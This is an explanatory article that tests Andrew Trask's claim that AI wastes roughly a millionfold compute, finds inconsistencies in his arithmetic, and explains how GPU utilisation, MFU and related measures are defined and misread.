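# Does AI use less than a millionth of the compute available to it? Utilisation and compute productivity

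## What does it mean to use a millionth of the available compute?

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform for artificial intelligence. Developers need it to build an AI model and again every time someone uses the model, and paying for it is among the largest costs of the leading AI companies. Two ratios describe how well they use it. Utilisation is the share of a stated capacity that they use, such as how much of its top speed a chip reaches. Compute productivity is the amount of a specified result, at a specified quality, that they get per unit of compute. Either ratio can change without the other, but people often treat a figure for one as evidence about the other.

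Andrew Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that current AI uses roughly a million times more compute than its results require. His argument is almost entirely about algorithms. Restating it as "AI uses less than a millionth of the compute available to it" is misleading because that sounds like a claim about idle chips.

### The basic quantities

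Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games and carry out many of these operations at once. The H100, a widely used chip from the American maker Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The peak is the highest speed the maker states for a given number format, and real programs run slower.

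A language model is a very large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, likens them to knobs. During training, a computer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Using the finished model is called inference. To write an answer, the model computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and computes the next.

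Two rules of thumb connect these quantities. In a plain model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so generating a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The first 2 go on the prediction, and about 4 more on working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. So:

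- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Both rules leave out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes substantial for long texts. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the parameter count in both rules should be the number it uses, called its active parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens requires about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 running at peak would need 190 years, and 10,000 of them would need a week. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the trained model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 at peak can do in a fifth of a second. If the million-fold claim applied in full to this training run, a single chip could complete it in under two hours.

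### Where the claim comes from

In *Interviewing Andrew Trask on how language models should store (and access) information*, Nathan Lambert introduces Trask as a leader of OpenMined, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and a doctoral student at Oxford. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software that lets people use data without its owners handing it over. Trask's post on GPU demand first appeared in his newsletter, and OpenMined republished it. The post links to a news report "from last Friday" about the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, which suggests Trask wrote it in the second half of October 2025.

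Trask wrote the post for investors, executives and policymakers. He objects that forecasts of GPU demand lump together the compute that AI needs and the compute that it wastes. He promises to survey sources of waste that together amount to "a ~1e6 distortion" (1e6 is a million). His arithmetic gives anything from 140,000 to about 5.5 billion, so the million stands for a very wide range. He also admits that the estimate rests on intuition.

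Trask uses "waste" in an unusually broad sense. If a new version of an algorithm achieves the old result with a tenth of the compute, he counts roughly 90% of the old version's compute as waste, even if nobody knew the better method at the time. By that standard, nearly every early version of a technology is wasteful. Trask does think some of the waste was a choice. He says laboratories racing to be first could rationally spend $100 million on a three-month training run when $10 million would have produced the same model in eight months.

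OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* makes a shorter version of the claim. It promises "6+ orders of magnitude more data, compute" from a different way of building AI. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. An AI system has attribution-based control when data owners decide which of its predictions their data supports and users decide which sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

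This connects to saving arithmetic through sparsity, the practice of using only part of a model for each token. A system can give a hospital control over its contribution only if that contribution sits in a separable part of the model, and the system can also skip that part when the question is about chess. OpenMined's position paper *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* proposes to keep grammar, logic and reasoning in a dense core that every prediction uses, and to divide facts and specialist knowledge by source. Trask made much the same distinction in the conversation with Lambert, between the "syntactic" and the "semantic" information in a language model.

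It is not yet known whether large models can work this way. The position paper lists three assumptions that still need experiments: that networks can separate common from source-specific information, that the source-specific part can be divided further by source, and that the pieces combine efficiently. The compute saving depends on the same assumptions. If most questions draw on knowledge from every source, the model can skip less computation.

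### Three meanings of "available"

None of these texts states the claim as a share of available compute. Trask states it as a multiple of what is necessary. The multiple can be converted into a share as long as "available" keeps the same meaning, but the word has at least three meanings, and they differ enormously in how large a factor they could yield.

Suppose that all the world's AI chips, at peak for a year, could perform C operations. Let *a* be the share of that capacity in chips that are running the AI work in question, *b* the share of peak that those chips reach, and *c* the share of their arithmetic that a better algorithm would still need. The year's results then required only

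a × b × c × C

operations. Someone who says that AI uses a millionth of its compute could be talking about any of the factors, or about the product.

**Idle hardware** lowers *a*. The chips exist, but they are unused or belong to someone with other plans for them. The possible gain depends on whose point of view one takes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for around 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If those three companies acquired every other AI chip on Earth, they would have three to five times as much compute as before. OpenMined may partly mean this when it promises "more compute", since its introduction to attribution-based control also describes nations drawing on computing resources around the world without centralising them. Existing AI chips cannot provide a millionfold increase in this way.

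**Lost speed on busy chips** lowers *b*. A busy chip can still run far below its peak speed because its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for data. The percentage of peak speed a chip reaches also limits how much it can improve. A chip at 40% of peak can speed up by a factor of 2.5 at most.

**Avoidable arithmetic** lowers *c*. The chips may run at full speed, but they perform operations that a better method could skip without losing anything. Trask compares this to a librarian who, when asked for the rules of chess, reads every book in the building to find the first word of the answer, then reads them all again to find the second. No hardware figure sets a ceiling on this factor, which Trask thinks is limited by how far human knowledge divides into unrelated parts.

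His argument is about *c*. He says that "LLM waste lives in software" (an LLM is a large language model), and the remedies he discusses are activating less of a model per token, making models smaller and retraining them less often. His estimate doesn't use utilisation figures. The Alibaba report is the one exception, because it concerns idle hardware. *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the company served the same set of models with 213 chips instead of 1,192 by letting several models share a chip. This reduced the number of chips by a factor of 5.6 without making the models themselves more efficient. The result therefore supports Trask's warning that demand for chips can fall quickly, but does little to support his explanation of why.

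A low utilisation figure therefore neither proves nor refutes the million-fold claim. A chip could run at full speed on operations the task doesn't need, or at a small fraction of its peak while performing only necessary ones. Utilisation can even fall when a program becomes more efficient. For example, an engineer might find a way to skip half of the arithmetic in a program that keeps its chips at 40% of peak. Skipping makes the work irregular, so the running time falls by only a fifth. The chips now perform half the operations in four fifths of the time, which lowers utilisation from 40% to 25%, so anyone watching utilisation alone would conclude that the faster program was worse.

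The same example shows that cutting FLOP by a factor of a million could cut GPU demand, which Trask set out to forecast, by much less. Buyers pay for chips and hours, so a method that removes 99.9999% of the operations cuts the bill by a factor of a million only if the chips handle the remaining operations as efficiently as the original ones, and GPUs are most efficient on large, regular blocks of arithmetic. Trask concedes the point in passing when he writes that "GPUs reward a lack of sparsity", and he looks to different hardware, particularly analog computing, to get round it.

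### The sister claim about data

Trask has made a parallel claim about data, which is easy to confuse with the one about compute because both use the figure of one million. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm dispute the common view that AI developers have run out of training material. The largest training set they found, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is about 180 terabytes of text. They put the world's digitised data at 180 zettabytes, which is a billion times as much. In their summary they write "over a million times", which is true but understates the ratio by a factor of a thousand, though elsewhere in the essay they write "a billion". A million is roughly the ratio they give between the world's data and the holdings of the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages.

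Other OpenMined texts give different numbers. *No, AI hasn't run out of data* says AI uses less than 0.01% of all data, which implies a multiple above 10,000. The position paper claims six orders of magnitude in its abstract and "less than 0.03%" a few lines later. The second figure apparently comes from the paper's estimate that people write about 55 quadrillion tokens a year, some 3,500 times the size of the largest training sets. That estimate is shaky, because the same passage gives 150 trillion tokens a day as the total for all human text but over 1,850 trillion a day for email and instant messages alone.

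The gap between a billion and 3,500 comes mostly from the units. Bytes measure storage, which has very little to do with how much a model could learn. An hour of high-definition video can fill a few gigabytes, while its transcript might fill 50 kilobytes. The video holds information that the transcript lacks, but hardly 50,000 times as much that is useful to a language model. Backups and duplicate files inflate the total further, as do years of unremarkable sensor readings. How much a model can learn from data depends on whether the data is new to it. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of an AI system that has fully absorbed a textbook and can gain nothing more from it until a new edition appears.

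Trask and Strahm reasonably reply that private data includes health records, financial transactions and industrial measurements, which organisations keep accurate because they depend on them. A small fraction of this data could be very valuable. But this argument supports the value of particular datasets, and it would be just as strong if the multiple were a hundred.

More data would not by itself make compute more productive, either. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model of fixed size on 3,500 times more text takes 3,500 times more compute. Trask and Strahm rely on this proportionality when they argue that laboratories cannot be hiding training sets 10 to 100 times larger than the known ones, because the chips needed to process them would be noticed. To avoid this increase in compute, they propose keeping much of the data outside the model's core, in separate modules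 or databases that the system consults only when a question requires them, which is again a form of sparsity. Using data on anything like the scale they describe therefore depends on much of the compute claim being true.

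## How was the million-fold figure calculated?

Trask multiplies three savings. Sparsity would cut compute by 4,000 to 39 million times, and smaller models would cut it by another 10 to 40 times. An end to retraining would remove five sevenths of what remains, which is a factor of 3.5. Trask calls the result "napkin math":

- lowest estimate: 4,000 × 10 × 3.5 = 140,000
- highest estimate: 39,000,000 × 40 × 3.5 = 5,460,000,000

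Both products are correct. Almost all of their size comes from sparsity, since the other two savings together give a factor of only 35 to 140. The estimate depends mainly on the sparsity figures of 4,000 and 39 million, which Trask got from the size of libraries.

### Sparsity: from section to book to page

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Trask compares it to a librarian who reads the whole library before saying each word. An ordinary librarian, asked how to play chess, would walk to the games section, take down a book on chess and open it at the rules. Trask counts how much reading each of these steps avoids.

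Trask thinks AI has already taken the first step. Developers using a design called mixture of experts divide much of the network into blocks and send each token through only some of them. He credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with popularising the design and puts the saving at 25 to 50 times. He compares this to dividing the library into 50 sections and reading only one.

The next step is to pick a single book. Trask notes that the average American library holds 116,481 items and that the world has about 130 million different books. From these figures he calculates that each section holds 1,933 to 2.6 million books. Picking a single page of that book increases the saving by another factor of 100 to 300. He argues that libraries are a fair guide because their subject headings reflect real divisions in knowledge. For example, cutting an avocado doesn't require knowledge of ancient Greek.

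A library's layout shows how finely people can divide stored facts, but it reveals little about how much work it takes to use them. The librarian who finds the right page still has to read English, understand the question and compose a reply. Trask agrees that this ability, which he calls the "cognitive core", is separate and says that every answer probably needs it, but his calculation allots it no compute. If the core took up just 1% of the parameters that a model like DeepSeek's uses for each token, sparsity could reduce compute by at most another factor of 100, however finely the model divided its facts.

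### Smaller models

Overparameterisation means giving a model more parameters than it needs to hold what it finally learns. Trask asks the reader to imagine stocking a library with 30 trillion words of books in an alien language. The person shelving them can only guess from the shapes of the characters which books belong together. As the shelves fill up, each new book knocks an old one to the floor. This represents catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it learns something new. Overparameterisation is like buying ten times too many shelves, which makes the sorting easier.

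The factor of 10 to 40 is his summary of research on shrinking models, including distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one) and pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little). He cites no particular result for it. He suspects that rediscovering how knowledge is organised wastes far more, and mentions 1,000 times as a possibility, but leaves that out of the calculation.

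### An end to retraining

Trask says that laboratories usually train a model from scratch when they want a more capable one. A cognitive core that held only language and reasoning, and looked up facts elsewhere, would rarely go out of date. Developers might retrain it once a year or less, and the whole industry could share one. Trask counts this as roughly a 100% cut in training. Using OpenAI as a guide, he takes training to be 5/7 of compute spending at leading laboratories, so about 2/7 of that spending would remain.

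He gives no source for the 5/7, but it matches an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They found shares of 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. If OpenAI had skipped only its final runs, its compute bill would have fallen by about 7%, a factor of 1.07 instead of 3.5.

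Discovering how to build a cognitive core takes experiments, so some would still be needed without the next big run. Trask could reply that many experiments exist only to prepare for that run and would stop along with it, which is surely true of some.

Newer figures from Anthropic are close to Trask's share. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Removing all of that would cut spending by a factor of about 3. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about 2, so the share varies a good deal. Internal use includes Anthropic's own use of its model, Claude, which would continue if training stopped.

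The assumption that training falls to zero matters much more than a factor of 3.5 suggests. Trask's other two savings shrink inference to a 40,000th of its present size or less, so even a little leftover training would account for most of the remaining compute. If laboratories kept using 1% of the compute they now use for training and research, total compute could not fall by more than a factor of 140. Trask does expect sparsity and smaller models to reduce the compute needed for training as well. But if training shrinks by the same factor as inference rather than disappearing, the factor of 3.5 no longer applies and the lowest estimate becomes 40,000.

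### Errors in the arithmetic

The library steps do not multiply to the range that Trask uses. Going from sections to books to pages saves 1,933 × 100 = 193,300 times at the low end and 2.6 million × 300 = 780 million times at the high end. He uses 4,000 and 39 million without explaining the difference. He may have taken out DeepSeek's saving a second time, because 193,300 divided by 50 is 3,866, and 780 million divided by 20 is exactly 39 million. That would be a mistake, since he had already divided the library into 50 sections. (The 1,933 is slightly off as well: 116,481 divided by 50 is about 2,330.)

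A few lines later he suggests 100 to 10,000 books per section, again with 100 to 300 pages per book, and says that this "intuitively drives" his estimate. Multiplying those numbers gives a range of 10,000 to 3 million. The post therefore implies three different ranges for sparsity, whose upper limits differ by up to a factor of 260.

Trask also says there are four sources of waste but numbers only three. The missing one is probably a lack of caching, because his description of the wasteful library includes a librarian who rereads a 500-page document for every word of a 100-word answer. Language models avoid most of that work by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. Trask says GPT-3 did this too, and he rightly leaves this source of waste out of the product.

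He calculates a range of 140,000 to 5.46 billion, then concludes that a reduction of 100,000 to 10 million times "seems very plausible". He gives no reason for dropping everything above 10 million, which is more than half of the calculated range when measured in powers of ten. On the same scale, a million is the midpoint of the shortened range, while the midpoint of the full range is about 28 million. Elsewhere in the post he gives the remaining saving as 100,000 to a billion.

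He was right to drop the top of his range, though. In a model with a trillion parameters, a saving of 25 to 50 times, like the one he credits to DeepSeek, leaves 20 to 40 billion active parameters. Dividing that by 39 million for sparsity and by 40 for smaller models leaves between 13 and 26, which is too few to encode English grammar. His lowest factors leave 500,000 to a million, which is very small but not obviously absurd, and experiments on sparse models can test how close anyone has come to that level.

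### Savings compared with what?

Trask says he will measure waste relative to the generation of GPT-2 and GPT-3, before laboratories made much use of sparsity. But he measures the sparsity saving relative to DeepSeek, calling it "additional" to the 25- to 50-fold saving already achieved. The saving from smaller models is measured relative to GPT-3, and the share of spending on training appears to come from OpenAI's accounts for 2024.

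A consistent comparison with GPT-3 would include DeepSeek's saving and give a range of 3.5 million to 273 billion. Developers were distilling and pruning models well before Trask wrote, so a consistent comparison with the models of late 2025 would leave out whatever part of the 10- to 40-fold saving from those methods they had already obtained. His title concerns present demand for GPUs, so the relevant comparison is with current models, which lowers the estimate.

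### Counting the same saving twice

Trask's multiplication also assumes that each saving remains fully available after the others, which is doubtful for sparsity and smaller models. Suppose a sparse model has a trillion parameters and uses 10 million of them per token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 20 million FLOP. If engineers then delete 900 billion parameters that a token does not use, the model needs less memory, but that token still takes 20 million FLOP. To get the full factor of ten, the engineers must also remove nine tenths of the parameters that each token uses. Removing half of them would only halve the compute.

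The overlap is probably large. Trask describes the excess parameters as "redundant copies and empty space", and a model that used only the parameters relevant to a query would already skip them.

The gain from smaller models also overlaps with the gain from ending retraining. Trask introduces the factor of 10 to 40 as a gain in training efficiency, and later says that ending retraining "overwhelms" it. Yet his formula still multiplies by 10 to 40 after removing training entirely.

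OpenMined's position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, cites a saving that fits under all three headings. According to the paper, RETRO, a language model that looks up passages in an outside database, matches GPT-3 with 7.5 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, or about 23 times fewer. This could count as sparsity, because the model uses only a few of the stored passages. It could also count as a smaller model, or as a step towards ending retraining, because people can update the database without changing the model. If the same factor of 23 were entered under each heading, the product would be about 12,000.

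Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Trask's published calculation | 140,000 | 5.46 billion |
| Library steps multiplied correctly | 6.8 million | 109 billion |
| 100 to 10,000 books per section | 350,000 | 420 million |
| All savings measured from GPT-3 | 3.5 million | 273 billion |
| Smaller models save no further inference compute | 14,000 | 137 million |
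| Training shrinks as much as inference but continues | 40,000 | 1.56 billion |
| Sparsity is the only saving | 4,000 | 39 million |

A million falls inside five of the seven ranges. They are so wide that this is very weak evidence for it.

### What Trask says about the uncertainty

Trask admits that he relied on intuition, and says that libraries can give only a rough order of magnitude. Even that overstates the precision, because his highest estimate is 39,000 times his lowest. He also admits to guessing which optimisations GPT-3 had, because OpenAI never released the model's code.

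His most important caveat is that the answer depends more on "the world" than on AI, because a model can ignore only the facts that are irrelevant to the question. The napkin calculation assumes that knowledge can be separated very finely, but OpenMined's position paper still lists separability among its untested assumptions.

Trask also invites readers to make their own estimate, with a poll asking what percentage of all human knowledge is required to explain the rules of chess. The options run from 0.1% down to less than 0.00001%. Readers are then supposed to divide the implied saving by the 25 to 50 times that DeepSeek has already saved. An answer of 0.1% leaves a saving of only 20 to 40 times, and Trask's minimum of 4,000 requires an answer of 0.001% or less. The poll has no option above 0.1%, so it excludes anyone who thinks that explaining chess draws on a substantial part of what a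 model knows about language and people.

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the calculation. The only comment on the Substack version is friendly and comes from a reader with a pending patent on a sparse system.

### Why would laboratories leave so much unsaved?

Even a 1,000-fold saving would be worth billions of dollars to a leading laboratory, so Trask has to explain why none has achieved it. He points mainly to competition between the laboratories. The one with the best model attracts researchers, investors and early users, and customers can switch to a rival's model with almost no effort.

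He adds a historical reason. Researchers found that chips developed for video games suited neural networks, then began choosing methods that suited the chips, even when those methods learned less from each example. He thinks the incentives are now changing, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5, which used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. By his figures, AI already gets ten times cheaper every year, so a million-fold fall in cost would take six years at that pace.

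The race is a good explanation for why laboratories would tolerate a tenfold inefficiency, as in Trask's example of the $100 million training run. It doesn't explain well why they would tolerate an inefficiency of thousands of times that engineers already knew how to remove, because a laboratory that removed it could train a far more capable model on the same chips and win. More likely, nobody knows how to get most of the saving yet, and Trask calls these research areas "unfinished".

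Laboratories also have less room to waste compute than they did in the years he describes. Anthropic said in its filing, according to Tom's Hardware, that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, a factor of about 1.7, through lower prices and better efficiency.

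## How is the use of an AI chip measured?

Laboratories that are short of compute have good reason to track how much of it they use. They can choose from several measures, which differ in what counts as use and in the capacity they compare it with. The same chip doing the same job can therefore score 100% on one measure and about 1% on another.

### Is the chip busy?

The coarsest measure covers only whether a chip has a job. The cloud company Modal, in *I paid for the whole GPU* (2025), calls it allocation utilisation:

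allocation utilisation = chip-seconds running a customer's program ÷ chip-seconds paid for

A company that rents 100 chips and runs programs on 60 of them has allocated 60% of its chips. This share is roughly the factor *a* from the first section. It doesn't measure what a chip does once a program has started. The program may spend its first minutes copying a model's parameters from disk, and the GPU counts as allocated during that time even though it is doing nothing.

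When engineers quote "GPU utilisation" they usually mean the percentage shown by nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it in terms of kernels, which are the pieces of a program that run on the GPU itself:

GPU utilisation = time with at least one kernel running ÷ length of the sample period

The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. The formula doesn't account for how much of the chip the kernel occupies. An H100 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *GPU utilization* notes that a kernel on a single unit still makes the chip read as busy. The tool can therefore show 100% while the other 131 units are empty. GPUs also exchange data by running kernels, so if an exchange deadlocks, the tool shows full utilisation although no work is getting done. Modal detects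 this fault by monitoring the chips' power draw and heat.

Specialists disagree about what the utilisation figure means. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, describes it as the share of processing units that are executing, a stricter measure than the one in Nvidia's reference guide. He quotes Nvidia's claim that its systems run "at or near peak utilization continuously" on AI work, and calls it a half-truth at best. But if utilisation means only that some kernel is running, the claim could easily be correct.

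*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured how misleading the figure can be by training small language models on single GPUs of six types with different batch sizes (the number of text samples a chip processes at once). On AMD's MI210, the monitoring tool showed 100% at every batch size, while the chip's useful arithmetic rose from 1.2% of peak with a batch of one to 44.3% with a batch of 128. On Nvidia's chips, the tool's reading rose from 40–55% to around 90%, but useful arithmetic on the A100 rose 70-fold, from 0.4% to 28.1% of peak. The experiments ran with some standard software optimisations switched off, so a professional team would probably get more useful arithmetic from the same chips, but this doesn't affect the contrast between the two measures.

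### What are the processing units doing?

Nvidia's data-centre software provides finer counters, which Nvidia's *Profiling* guide documents. One is the activity of the multiprocessors:

multiprocessor activity = share of time with at least one group of threads active, averaged over all multiprocessors

By this measure, a kernel running on one unit of an H100 would score 0.8% instead of 100%. Nvidia says a value below 50% probably means ineffective use, and 80% or more is "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective use. Use can be ineffective even at a high value because threads waiting for data from memory count as active.

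A second counter covers the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. They do nearly all the arithmetic in AI models:

tensor activity = cycles in which the tensor cores are working ÷ all cycles

This is much closer to a measure of arithmetic, but it is an average. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors are working constantly or that all of them are working a fifth of the time. It is also a share of cycles, and the chip completes fewer cycles per second when it lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, corrects for this by multiplying tensor activity by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. In 3,500 controlled matrix multiplications, the result was usually within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true share of peak.

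What they are estimating is close to hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU):

HFU = operations the chips perform per second ÷ peak operations per second

HFU includes operations that contribute nothing to the result. For example, GPUs process matrices in fixed-size tiles. If a matrix doesn't fill the last tile, the software pads it with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2–3% to the operations for large, well-aligned matrices, and sometimes more than 50% for very small ones.

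### Model FLOP utilisation

Google researchers introduced model FLOP utilisation (MFU) in 2022, in the paper on their language model PaLM. It includes only the arithmetic that the model's mathematics requires:

MFU = tokens per second × required FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second)

For training, the PaLM formula for the required FLOP per token, as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives it, is

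6*N* + 12*LHQT*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads in each layer, *Q* the size of each head and *T* the length of the text in tokens. The first term is the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, and the second adds the computation between tokens, called attention, that the rule leaves out. Attention is a modest addition at ordinary text lengths. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, count 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than the simple rule gives. Since some teams include attention and others don't, a difference of a few points between two published MFU figures may mean nothing.

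MFU leaves out recomputed arithmetic. The forward pass through a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard them and compute them again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token without training the model any further.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that full recomputation made one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model 39% slower. They then recomputed only results that take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. With this and a better way of dividing the work between chips, a training step for a model the size of GPT-3 took 13.75 seconds instead of 18.13. HFU barely changed, since the slower version works out at about 52% and they reported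 52.8% for the faster one. MFU rose from about 39% to 51.4%, in line with the gain in speed.

People who work with these measures still mix them up. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run with a reported MFU of 26%, although the chips' counters showed 34%. They added the recomputed operations to the formula, got 33%, and treated the lower figure as an error. But 26% was the correct MFU by the PaLM definition, and the 33% figure is an HFU because it includes recomputed operations.

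MFU counts the arithmetic the model requires, which may be far more than the task requires. It therefore estimates *b*, the share of peak that busy chips reach, and does not measure *c*, the avoidable arithmetic. However, Modal divides by all the capacity a customer has paid for, including idle hours, so its version of MFU already includes *a*, and multiplying it by *a* would count the idle time twice.

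### A worked example: Llama 3

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives nearly everything needed to calculate how long it should have taken to train its largest model. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100s. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak 16-bit speed as 989 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP).

- Compute required: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵.
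- Peak of all the chips: 16,384 × 989 × 10¹² = 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
- Speed at 40% MFU: 6.48 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- Time: 3.79 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6.48 × 10¹⁸ = 5.85 million seconds, or 68 days.

At peak speed the run would have taken 27 days. The assumption of 40% is realistic, because Meta measured 400 teraFLOP per second per chip with all 16,384 in use, which it reported as an MFU of 41%. The MFU was 43% in a stage on 8,192 chips and 38% in a stage with very long texts.

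The real run used more than 68 days of chip time. The model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. MFU averaged about 35% over those hours. Meta says the chips spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so interruptions could explain most of the ten extra days. Later training stages, which are not counted in the 15.6 trillion tokens, may explain the rest.

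### Which peak?

The 400 teraFLOP per second is a measurement. Turning it into a percentage requires a choice of peak, and for the H100 there are several candidates:

| Peak of one H100 | TeraFLOP per second | Llama 3's 400 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 40% |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 20% |
| 16-bit, advertised "with sparsity" | 1,979 | 20% |
| 8-bit, advertised "with sparsity" | 3,958 | 10% |
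| 16-bit, at the clock speed under sustained load | 731 | 55% |

Chips multiply shorter numbers faster, so the 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak. Meta quotes its MFU for 16-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit peak, 989, is the appropriate one for judging how well its software ran. Someone asking what the chips could have done in any format could reasonably use the 8-bit peak, 1,979, but would have to show that 8-bit training produces an equally good model.

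The "with sparsity" figures are harder to defend. They apply only if two of every four parameters are zero, in a pattern that lets the hardware skip them, and most models don't meet that condition. This kind of sparsity has little to do with the kind in Trask's argument. Modal warns readers to look for the asterisk that marks these figures in manufacturers' datasheets. Figures with and without sparsity are easy to confuse for the H100, because its 16-bit peak with sparsity equals its 8-bit peak without it.

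The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's newer GB200 does. The GB200's 16-bit peak is 2,500 teraFLOP per second, and its 4-bit peak is four times that. A program that runs on it at 1,000 teraFLOP per second therefore reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak but 10% of the 4-bit peak. Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect in a training run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. When engineers switched to 16-bit arithmetic alone to look for faults, the speed stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the peak used to calculate it was lower.

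For mixed runs they calculate an effective peak, the average speed of a chip that performs each part of the work at the peak for that part's format. If half the operations are 16-bit and half are 4-bit, the effective peak of a GB200 is 4,000 teraFLOP per second. The simple average, 6,250, would be too high because the chip spends most of its time on the slower half. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always uses the 16-bit peak instead. That makes speeds easy to compare, but an 8-bit program could in principle score above 100%.

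The last row of the table concerns power. The 989 figure is based on tensor cores running at 1,830 MHz. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large 16-bit matrices continuously, limits on power and temperature held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz. At that speed the chip can't exceed 731 teraFLOP per second, or 74% of its official peak, however good the software is. A real training run keeps the tensor cores less busy and may hold a higher clock, so 55% is only a rough guide to how close Llama 3 came to the physical limit. Meta also reports, in a passage quoted by Willison, that training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of the midday heat.

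Depending on these choices, the Llama 3 figure ranges from 10% to 55%, a factor of five or six. That is enough to make a comparison between two laboratories misleading, but it is tiny next to a factor of a million.

### Counting the arithmetic in mixture-of-experts models

The numerator of MFU can also be wrong, especially for mixture-of-experts models, where it should be calculated from active parameters only. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this and gives an MFU of 21%. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion per token, counting all of them makes its MFU 20 times too high. Somebody would notice an error that large, because the result would usually be far above 100%, but smaller errors are harder to spot.

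Pedersen and colleagues found a FLOP-counting error in a training job on 288 GPUs. Its reported MFU of 54% made it look like one of the most efficient jobs at the company, but the chips' counters showed 26%. The model shortened its internal representation of each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. The software counted FLOP as if the experts worked with all 2,048, which inflated the total about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18%. In another family of models, the software counted every layer as an ordinary dense one and reported 25% where the counters showed 16%.

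Across 608 training jobs, the correlation between reported MFU and the counter readings was 0.53. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers removed the 82 jobs affected by these two mistakes. An MFU figure for a new type of model is therefore somewhat suspect unless the model's developers have checked it against the hardware counters.

### Memory bandwidth utilisation

A chip must fetch parameters from memory before it can multiply anything by them. When it generates text for a single user, it fetches every active parameter to produce one token and performs only about 2 FLOP with each, so the speed of the memory usually sets the pace. Memory bandwidth utilisation is more informative than MFU in such cases:

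memory bandwidth utilisation = bytes the model must read per step × steps per second ÷ peak bytes per second

A dense model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 running this model for one user at 150 tokens per second reads 2.4 terabytes per second from its memory, which is 72% of its maximum of 3.35. It also performs 2.4 teraFLOP per second, so its MFU is 0.24%. Kernels run almost without a pause, so the monitoring tool shows utilisation close to 100%.

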